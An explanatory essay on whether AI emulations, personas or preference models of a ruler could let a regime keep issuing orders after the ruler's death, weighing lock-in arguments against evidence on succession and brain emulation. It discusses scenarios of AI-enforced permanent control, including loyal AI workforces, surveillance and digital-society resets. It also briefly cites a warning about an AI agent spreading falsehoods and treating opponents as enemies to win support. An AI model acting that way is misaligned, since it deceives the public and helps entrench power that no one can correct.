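# AI emulations and personas of a ruler as a way to rule after death

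## How could a ruler go on ruling after death?

Posthumous rule by AI is the idea that a computer copy of a ruler could keep giving orders after the ruler dies. The copy might be a simulation of the ruler's brain, an AI model that talks and reasons like the ruler, or a program that predicts what the ruler would have chosen. No country is governed this way today. The idea comes up mainly in writing about lock-in, which is when some feature of society becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. Writers on lock-in are interested in rulers' deaths because death has so far limited how long one person can keep a country on the same course.

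A ruler can leave a will, a constitution or a doctrine, and people may follow it for centuries. But when something comes up that the ruler never considered, a living person has to decide what the will or doctrine implies, and the decision is then that person's. An heir can also deal with new questions, but gives the heir's own answers. Death ends a ruler's ability to hear about a new matter and issue an order on it. Posthumous rule here means issuing such new orders after death, not just having lasting influence.

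### Three kinds of copy

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To build one, engineers would need a map of the brain's cells and their connections, plus enough recordings of its activity to work out how the cells behave. The result would be something like a mind, able to take in a briefing, ask for more information and change its view. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the groundwork is incomplete even for small animals. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method had yet recorded a whole brain in any organism at the level of single neurons and spikes. (The report counts a recording as whole if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once.) Existing models are partial. Those of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce specific behaviours, and those of the fruit fly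 reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits.

An AI persona is a general AI model made to speak and reason as a particular person. Its builders work from the ruler's own words and other people's records of the ruler. It can produce text, speech and video in the ruler's manner on any subject someone raises. AI personas of dead political leaders already exist.

Most AI personas run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of writing, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly so that the model calculates a higher probability for the piece that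 actually came next. This process stores grammar, facts and habits of argument in the weights. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run, copy or alter the model.

Developers can make a general model imitate a particular ruler in several ways, which are often combined. The simplest is to put instructions before the conversation that tell the model whom to imitate and what that person believed. Software can also search the ruler's papers for passages relevant to a question and give them to the model with the question. Neither method changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, developers do change the weights by training the model further on chosen material, such as forty years of the ruler's letters and speeches, which makes it more likely to write what the ruler would have written.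 But a fine-tuned model still retains most of what it learned from other people's writing. If the ruler left nothing on a subject, the model answers from that general training, and the answer may sound just as much like the ruler.

A preference model predicts what a person would choose, perhaps as a probability for each option, without having to talk or seem like that person. The ideal data is a record of the ruler's decisions that includes the options, what the ruler knew at the time, and which option the ruler took. Crude preference models are common, and streaming services use them to guess what each subscriber will watch next. A ruler's record contains far fewer decisions about war than a subscriber's contains clicks, so the same method has much less data. A persona can also serve as a preference model if someone asks it to pick from a list of options and ignores the prose around the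 answer.

All three need an operator, the living person or group that runs the copy and chooses its model, material, instructions and questions.

### What an order from a dead ruler would need

Whichever kind of copy a regime used, posthumous rule would need four things:

1. a judgement on the new matter
2. an order that expresses the judgement
3. proof that the order is genuine
4. people or machines that carry it out

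When a living ruler gives the generals an order in person, that one act supplies the judgement, the order and the proof that the order is genuine. With a copy, the three are supplied separately, and each can fail on its own.

Suppose a ruler dies, and ten years later a flood moves the river that marks the country's northern border. A strip of farmland now lies on the far bank, and the neighbouring state has sent police to patrol it. The ruler never mentioned this strip. The ruler made many speeches about never giving up land, but once signed away a larger area to the same neighbour to get out of a war.

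The operator first has to get a judgement. With a brain emulation, the operator would brief the simulated ruler on ten years of news and let it deliberate. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses this use, in which whole human minds are preserved and asked about future choices. With a persona, the operator would describe the dispute, and the model would write an answer, perhaps drawing on the old speeches. With a preference model, the operator would have to list the options (send troops, go to arbitration, let it pass) and would get back something like 55, 35 and 10 percent. The ruler's record supports more than one answer here, so it is hard to assess the copy's fidelity, meaning how often, and on which questions, it decides as the original person would have.

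A judgement such as "hold the land" must be turned into orders before anyone can carry it out. Someone has to decide which brigade moves and when, whether it may fire on the police, and who talks to the neighbour's foreign minister. An emulation or a persona could draft these orders, well or badly, but a preference model cannot, so its operator or an official would write them and decide whatever the prediction left open.

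The general who receives the order then needs a reason to believe it is genuine. A recording of the ruler's voice proves little once anyone with ordinary software can imitate a voice. A digital signature is better because it shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the message, but it doesn't show how the operator put the question or whether someone had altered the model's weights. Similar doubt can arise even when a living ruler stays out of sight. In *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported that Mojtaba Khamenei did not send even a written message to the main funeral ceremonies for his father and predecessor, which left people guessing at his plans. He could in principle end the guessing by appearing in public, which a dead ruler cannot do.

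Finally, the brigade's commander has to carry out the order, and may accept that it is authentic but still see no reason to risk soldiers for a program. If officers do obey, the copy has accepted authority, meaning that people treat its orders as binding. Whether it has any right to rule is a separate, moral question. Machines that carried out orders directly would reduce the need for the officers' agreement, but people would still have to build and maintain the machines, and someone would control them.

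### Heirs and rivals

Autocrats already have a practical reason to want a successor who would act exactly as they would. A regime may change course or break up when power passes to a new ruler, a risk known as the succession problem. The obvious remedy is to name an heir, but this creates another danger.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) explains why an autocrat is at risk with or without an heir. An autocrat keeps generals, ministers and business leaders loyal by sharing income with them. As the autocrat ages, this arrangement loses its value because nobody knows who will pay them after the autocrat dies. Without an heir, they cannot agree in advance on whom to back, so they prepare for a fight. Some may be tempted to stage a coup early, since the others could rally round its leader if it succeeded. Naming an heir removes that uncertainty. But the heir gains from the ruler's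 death and attracts allies and influence, and so has both a motive and the means to overthrow the ruler. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

*Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a ruler and an heir fear each other. The heir worries about being removed and keeps a low profile while gathering power, and the ruler grows less tolerant as that power increases. In the model, open conflict is most likely in the middle of the relationship. Near the end of life, the ruler has less to gain from replacing the heir.

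Recent history has plenty of examples of succession plans that went wrong for the ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) note in *After Putin* that many observers trace the elite unrest before Egypt's 2011 revolution to Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be making way for his wife. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan seemed to have succeeded when he stepped down in 2019 for a successor of his choosing and kept the chairmanship of the Security Council, but in January 2022 the successor took that post too.

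A chosen heir may not continue the ruler's policies either, or even stay in office. Mao Zedong chose Hua Guofeng as his successor, but Deng Xiaoping sidelined Hua within a few years. The two leaders Deng then chose to run the party also lost their posts, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

The best-known remedy is primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that it works because a son is so much younger than his father that he can wait to inherit. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer lost their thrones by force where the eldest son inherited. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that written constitutional rules of succession matter more than family or party in modern dictatorships. Such rules can make a coup against the incumbent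 less likely and strengthen the designated successor's position.

This makes a copy of the ruler look attractive. A copy that nobody switches on until the ruler is dead cannot plot against the ruler, and it would give the elite a known figure to rally round who had every reason to keep rewarding them. But the operator is a living person, and someone who knows they will control the copy after the ruler dies has much the same motive to plot as a crown prince.

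### How much changes when a ruler dies

The worry about rule after death assumes that a ruler's death matters a great deal. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that it does on Econlib's blog (2005), previewing a chapter on totalitarianism for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or had only been unlucky. He answered that succession is "the key to longevity", and that the great technological danger is therefore anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

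It is debatable how strongly two cases support this. In a later blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan himself called China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. But he also argued that successors will tend to be milder, because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, while a settled regime attracts cautious opportunists.

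The broader statistics seem to show the opposite. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that death in office, unlike most other ways of losing power, rarely leads to regime change. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, gives the main figures for all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
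| --- | --- | --- |
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Most regimes survived the ruler's death in office. One explanation is that the ruler leaves behind a circle of people who had chosen to support him or her until then, and who settle on a successor because they want to keep their privileges. Even where power had rested on one person, without a strong party or military behind it, only 22 percent of regimes collapsed at the ruler's death, compared with 6 percent of the more institutional ones.

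Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they stopped ageing, and described the result in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way of estimating how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of an event, here the loss of power. When he removed the effect of ageing, the average authoritarian leader gained about four years on top of a tenure of roughly twelve. He explained that few dictators die at home in bed and most lose power to the people around them. Caplan, by contrast, had estimated an 80 percent chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

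Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that standard the Soviet regime survived Stalin and the Chinese regime survived Mao, because the Communist Party kept power in both countries. Caplan was looking at what those governments did to people, which changed a lot, so both views can be right. In a 2022 article, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give some evidence for both. They find that after long-serving autocrats leave, authoritarian government usually continues, but repression tends to ease over the next five years, most of all when the ruler had held power personally. They add that this easing may be a return to normal, since such rulers become more repressive towards the end.

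Sandberg's four years comes from what he called "a little statistical model". It is an average over all authoritarian leaders, including the many who fall soon after taking power, before ageing can affect them. But among personalist rulers (those who keep power in their own hands) with twenty years or more in office since the Cold War, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death was the most common exit, at 40 percent, and at 50 percent for those aged 65 or over. These rulers are presumably the most likely to have the time and control to prepare a copy. The average is also a poor guide to the rare ruler who might hold on for centuries, and no dataset contains an ageless dictator.

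The figures on regime survival may be the bigger problem for a copy. If the inner circle usually keeps its position when the ruler dies, it does not need the ruler's continued orders to stay in power. The ruler's own policies tend to end, and officials who found them dangerous or expensive, as many of Stalin's and Mao's did, would have good reason to leave the copy switched off.

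## Who has argued that AI would allow it, and how does the argument run?

Officials can leave a dead ruler's copy switched off only while the regime depends on them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most developed argument that AI could make a regime last indefinitely, in which AI replaces the officials too. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that would pursue almost any goal they gave it for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

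An institution could exist to keep decisions democratic or to enforce a ban on some weapon, with no ruler involved. But another of their examples is an institution that always does what a particular group of humans would have wanted, and if the group has one member, the result is posthumous rule. The argument then has four premises: the regime can store a mind without loss, it can ask the stored mind about new cases, AI workers can carry out the answers, and a sufficiently dominant power can stop anyone from interfering.

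### Storing a mind and questioning it

A stored mind would be a very large file, and files pick up errors, for instance when a fault turns a 1 into a 0. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong in about 1 check in 3,400, and the majority of five in about 1 in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially with the number of copies, and more efficient codes give the same protection with much less storage. Repetition also protects calculations, if several machines run each step and pass on the most common result. It doesn't help if a fire destroys all the machines at once, so the regime would keep its files in many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy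 the files.

Writing also lasts, but it records too few of a person's views to settle new questions. For example, nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. An operator could question a brain emulation in as much detail as the case required. If emulation isn't possible, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests designing a new AI that would spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders and would hold a huge amount of data about them from which to predict their answers. For a single ruler, this would be a preference model built on far better data than old speeches. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI of this kind to arrive before brain emulations and to be easier to control, so an uploaded dictator is not their main scenario.

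They describe this part of the argument, that a mind could be kept and consulted once someone has captured it, as "solid". They are less definite about whether anyone can capture a mind, saying only that brain emulation will plausibly follow soon after AGI.

### AI workers and a power that nobody can stop

Every dictator so far has had to work through other people, such as generals and police chiefs, who have their own ambitions. States often fall because these people launch a coup or stand aside during one. AI workers that shared the institution's goal would do neither. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem), but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The workers would not have to be smarter than humans. A dominant regime could ban competing AI, so its own could be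 slow and expensive, with plenty of time for testing. And even an AI that got some of the ruler's values slightly wrong could seem preferable to a long line of heirs, each of whom would change something.

Even well-aligned AI has to keep learning about the world, and learning may change its values, as it does in people. Error correction can't prevent this drift, because the computer is working as it should. The proposed remedies include restarting the AI from its original state and having several copies vote. A very cautious regime could also ban philosophy, or halt technological change altogether, to avoid questions that the original values couldn't settle. The three authors call the premise about loyal AI workers "somewhat less certain" than the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have found and excluded every source of drift.

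The last premise concerns rebels and rival states. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could make far more loyal AI systems than its possible opponents could. It could then watch for anyone who tried to build weapons of mass destruction, set up a competing power or leave for space. The authors call this part solid too, except for the case of alien civilisations. But they assume the institution's dominance, and in their summary it arises because a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution. A dictator who wanted to rule the world after death would presumably have to gain that dominance some other way.

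The three say that they are mostly arguing that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They are especially confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation that stopped changing altogether could last that long. They also offer one general reason to expect lock-in of some kind. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it can't leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance that it has done so is 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that inescapable states exist, which critics dispute. It also gives no reason to think that the state would be rule by a dead person.

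A ruler who wanted only another thirty years would need much less than this. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a regime could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and invest in greater stability later. It might survive those decades without world dominance, as many ordinary dictatorships have.

### A Politburo of Stalins

The philosopher William MacAskill uses Stalin as an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay about events this century that could affect the very long-term future. He asks readers to imagine that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo (the Communist Party's top committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. "Absent external interference", MacAskill writes, such a regime could persist indefinitely.

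In this version the copies are both the ruler and the ruler's staff, so there is no operator to tamper with the orders and no general to ignore them. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out a difficulty with emulations in general, which is that many human goals are about oneself. Two copies of Stalin would agree that Stalin should be in charge, but each might mean himself. The real Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot, and he would probably not have felt safer among colleagues as ambitious and cunning as he was. They suggest altering emulations to make them more devoted to the common goal, or keeping them under strong institutional control. But altering an emulation of Stalin makes it less of a copy, and institutional control requires someone to run it.

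MacAskill thinks whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime does. On this view, an AI that enforced Stalin's values without resembling him at all would be just as worrying as one that kept Stalin himself alive. MacAskill also thinks a single country could lock in its institutions at home. They could last indefinitely if that country later came to dominate the world or held on to a stable share of global power.

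### Digital people, and a weak point

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a more extreme arrangement in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). He imagined whole societies of digital people, computer simulations of people that live in a virtual environment and react to it as the originals would. The head of an authoritarian government could reprogram this environment so that nobody could ever change who was in power. If a change was about to happen, the software would block it or return the society to an earlier state. Karnofsky called this "a disturbing thought", though he added that the same method could protect human rights permanently.

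In this scenario, the subjects' loyalty makes no difference because the ruler controls the computer they live in. This limits how far the scenario applies to a ruler whose subjects have bodies, since nobody can restore those subjects from a backup.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his own series of essays. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in his thinking. To support the idea a little better, he argued that past emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were because they died, new generations replaced the people they governed, they could monitor only a little of what went on, and droughts and other natural events upset their plans. (He added that most of today's governments want to improve things, not freeze them.) He thought advanced technology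 could weaken all of these causes of change, but he was much less sure that it would remove another one, attack by other societies.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had pressed that point on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a reply to Karnofsky's account of digital people. A totalitarian government survives by keeping potential rebels from coordinating, so it pays for spies and restricts news and contact with foreigners. These measures cost money and make people less productive, and governments that use them tend to lose to rivals that don't. Resetting a society would cost far more. In the world Hanson imagines, brain emulations do nearly all the work, including building and maintaining the computers they run on. A government that erased them and restored copies from generations ago would have a workforce whose skills were generations out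 of date.

The same problem would affect a copied ruler. A fresh copy of someone who died forty years ago would know nothing about the present army or economy, while one that had been running since then would know a lot but might have become inflexible. Hanson expects emulations in general to become inflexible. He thinks that even if they could run forever, they would have limited careers and then be replaced by younger, more flexible ones.

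He also doubted that surveillance would improve as much as people fear, because rebels could evade AI below human level by talking indirectly, even if the government read the surface of their simulated minds. Language models have since become much better at picking up hints, which weakens this objection. He also argued that lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help the rebels. This matters more for a regime with human police than for one with the AI workforce that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind.

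A comment under the post, apparently by Karnofsky, answered that a reset need not be total. A government could restore everyone's mind to an earlier state but keep the results of research, which would reduce the cost. Karnofsky also gave three reasons why military competition might end:

- Whoever first developed AI that automated science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months.
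- The major powers, aware of this danger, might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves to leaving each other alone.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

These are ways a regime might escape competition, but they don't show that a regime still facing it could sustain constant spying and resets. Hanson himself wrote on Overcoming Bias that he does worry about a world government, or about places where defence takes so few resources compared with attack that competition hardly matters. The two therefore mostly disagree about how likely it is that some power will escape competition.

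Hanson thinks it unlikely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argued that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor a takeover. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and that a decentralised world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Only one scenario in the book seemed to him capable of giving one power permanent control, that of a single AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of it.

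But competition can be slow to remove a regime that makes its country poorer. North Korea has been far poorer than South Korea for decades, and the Kim family still rules it. Rivals can also weaken a regime without fighting. *AGI and Lock-in* recounts Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. This would not happen with AI workers that were unaffected by how foreigners lived.

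A government that got rid of its rivals might still decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares large institutions with software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its separate parts come to depend on each other. Changes get harder to make, until someone replaces the program with a new one. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, although they don't seem to fail at a higher rate, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he took as evidence that states decay with age. He left open whether a world government would do the same.

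If the laws and departments under a ruler would become tangled over time, keeping the ruler unchanged would not obviously help. The regime could try to change as little as possible, since much of the decay in software comes from constant adaptation to new surroundings. But it would then be likely to fall behind neighbours that kept advancing, so this approach works only if the regime has already dealt with the threat from rivals.

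### Consulting dead leaders

A dead leader could also have a say in politics without AGI or world domination. *Will politicians and terrorist leaders live forever in an age of AI?*, a short 2024 essay for The Conversation by Mark Lacy of Lancaster University, raised the question for both kinds of leader. To keep consulting its dead leader, a party or militant group would need only an AI persona, because its members already revere the leader and nobody has to control a country. This would be posthumous rule only if members treated the persona's answers as binding. Otherwise the answers are advice, which the group's living leaders can ignore or quote selectively.

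In *Long Live Chairman Mao, Now Powered by AI*, the Chinese dissident Jianli Yang (2026) uses the phrase "digital immortality" in a different sense. AI models learn partly from Mao's speeches and campaigns and the testimony of his victims, so a chatbot can imitate him and, with enough coaxing, work through a problem using recognisably Maoist strategies. Yang says this does not amount to Mao's reincarnation. He is more worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An agent told to win support for a candidate might start repeating falsehoods and treating opponents as enemies because these tactics work, even if nobody told it to copy Mao. Mao's methods would then have outlived him, but nobody would be taking his orders. Yang is warning about what people authorise agents to do, and his article gives little support to the idea that a copy of Mao could govern.

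### Why choose a copy?

A ruler who wanted to control the future would have alternatives to a copy, and some look easier. The traditional one is a human heir, which brings the risk of plots and changes of course. Another is a purpose-built AI. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences. A ruler could order a successor with the right policies and no personal ambition, which may be safer than a copy with the original's ambition.

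A ruler could also leave written instructions to a loyal AI. MacAskill describes how this could work for a constitution. The regime trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI the power to do so. The regime also stores the AGI's weights in several places. Later, as the working systems learn and change, the regime reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the US Constitution's framers, to ask what they meant.

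For a dictator, this has a large practical advantage over a copy, because the ruler can test the AI on hard cases while alive and correct it. The ruler can also use it to run the government in the meantime. It doesn't require a brain scan, and nobody has to pretend that a program is a person, which might offend some of the people who have to obey it.

The disadvantage is that the ruler has to put the instructions into words. Experienced politicians often know whom to trust or when to back down without being able to state a rule, and a good copy might preserve some of that judgement. Instructions also can't cover every situation, as in the case of the river that moves. The ruler could add a clause telling the AI to do whatever the ruler would have wanted, but then the AI has to predict the ruler's choices, which makes it a preference model. In practice, a ruler would probably combine the two,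 with rules for most matters and a copy for the rest.

A copy may also appeal to a ruler for reasons that have little to do with policy. It gives supporters a familiar face and voice. The ruler may also hope to survive as the copy, a hope that no heir or set of instructions can offer.

Rulers would presumably rather stay alive than rely on a copy, which they would have to prove accurate and persuade generals to obey. MacAskill notes that if AI-driven research greatly extended human life, it could affect politics much as digital copies would, by keeping the same people in power indefinitely. But longer life doesn't protect against a coup, and Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. A ruler who doesn't age can also still be killed, whereas a copy can have backups in many places.

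On 3 September 2025 a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, talking as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. According to Oman Observer's *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that doctors could keep transplanting human organs, and that people could grow younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that some predict humans may live to 150 this century. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) pointed out that ageing affects the whole body, so repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to help much. Neither man mentioned AI copies in the audible parts of the conversation. The exchange suggests that some present rulers are interested in living longer, and a copy might appeal to them if medicine fails, but that is a guess.

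### What would have to be true

For a dead ruler to govern through a copy for a long time, as these writers imagine, several empirical claims would have to hold:

1. Engineers can build a copy that decides as the ruler would have decided, from a brain or from the records a ruler leaves.
2. The copy can learn about a changed world and judge questions the ruler never faced without drifting away from the ruler's values.
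3. The people who run the copy can't change its answers to suit themselves, or choose not to.
4. Officials and soldiers obey the copy, or AI workers can replace those who refuse.
5. If the regime runs many copies of the ruler, they cooperate and don't fight one another for control.
6. The regime can bear the cost of all this without losing to rivals or decaying from within.
7. Some ruler prefers a copy to the alternatives, and has enough power and time to set it up before dying.

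## Could a ruler's brain be emulated?

The largest brain fully mapped so far is a fruit fly's, but the steps towards emulating a human one are fairly well defined. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the framework in a 2008 roadmap, which distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

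Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors in an emulation if they are smaller than the brain's natural variation, since a brain is noisy and doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice. By this standard, an emulated ruler could sometimes make a different decision from the original, provided that the original might also have made it.

To copy a dead ruler, engineers would have to preserve the brain, image it, trace its neurons and connections, and infer how each cell behaves. Then they would have to run the resulting model on a computer and give it a body or other interface so that it could receive and answer questions.

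### Preserving the brain

A brain starts to deteriorate soon after its blood supply stops. One way to halt this is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which means fixing the tissue with chemicals and then storing it at a very low temperature. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, explain that the method preserves the brain's wiring and probably keeps proteins and other molecules in place. But the method ends all electrical activity in the brain.

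Long-term memory can apparently survive a halt in the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until this activity stops, without much effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors have recovered from the same state. Short-term memory probably depends on the momentary state of the cells, so a ruler's last conversations might not survive. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which roundworms learned a behaviour and still showed it after scientists froze and revived them. However, one of the paper's authors ran the experiment, nobody has independently replicated it, and a roundworm has only about 300 neurons.

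In all these cases the living brain started up again without anyone having to know where its memories were, but engineers would need to know this to read a preserved brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists on the question between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 came from the abstract listings of a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths. The respondents did not agree on how finely detailed a scan would have to be.

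The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Respondents also estimated the chance that scientists could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory. The median was 40 percent if the scientists had a map of the preserved brain but recordings only from other members of the species. It rose to 62 percent if they had also recorded from that individual's brain cells before death.

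The 40 percent figure is more relevant to a ruler. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report* suggests that recording all of them individually is "permanently out of reach".

These estimates also assume ideal preservation. Only 12 percent of the engram specialists and 7 percent of the conference group replied, and one of the survey's three authors works for a foundation concerned with biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. However, the invitation described the survey only as about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that preservation enthusiasts replied at a higher rate than others.

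### Imaging the brain and tracing its neurons

Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. To see synapses properly, microscopists need a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They usually cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so a ruler could not be scanned as a precaution and then keep ruling. The method is also slow. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the fruit fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

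Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into two or joins two together, and people have to correct the mistakes. The corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Such a map is called a connectome. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published one for a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

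Researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of mammal brains. The MICrONS consortium imaged one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The block contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up over a petabyte (a million gigabytes). By January 2025, people had corrected the mapped outgoing fibres of about 1,700 of those neurons. Another team imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. The team found about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them in the original release.

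The table shows how far this is from a whole human brain. The data column assumes two bytes for each cube 10 nanometres wide, or 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre. The cost columns give the number of neurons multiplied by $100, roughly the cost per neuron in recent zebrafish work, and by $1.

| | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Image data | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $1 per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
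| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 | 160 terabytes | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 80 terabytes | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | 1 exabyte | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200,000 | 2.4 zettabytes | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The first roundworm map, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. That may be optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting one difficult mouse neuron in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours and costs around $400.

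Microscopes are probably a bigger obstacle than storage. The 2.4 zettabytes would fill about 15 percent of the world's digital storage in 2025, but existing compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of 128, to about 19 exabytes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* estimates that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, so imaging one would take about 192,000 machine-years. To finish in five years, a regime would need about 38,000 microscopes, and only a handful of facilities now own several. The alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. It needs much cheaper equipment and can also show where particular proteins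 are, but so far it has been slower at this resolution.

AI has made the biggest difference to tracing neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to correct by hand, and could take 17 years. Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, now estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the whole job would cost about $100 million and take five years. Schons credits the drop to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, an AI tracing system from Google. In tests on high-quality images, PATHFINDER increased the rate of correction 84-fold.

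Even that may not be enough for a human brain. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, correcting a whole brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years, and an 84-fold improvement would still leave nearly 2 million. AI would have to do almost all of the checking as well.

### What the wiring leaves out

Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm's nervous system for forty years, but no one has fully emulated the worm. Schons argues that this is partly because there aren't enough recordings of its neurons. The worm twists and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the neurons, and the best recordings cover only about half of them. Another difficulty is that wiring alone doesn't determine behaviour.

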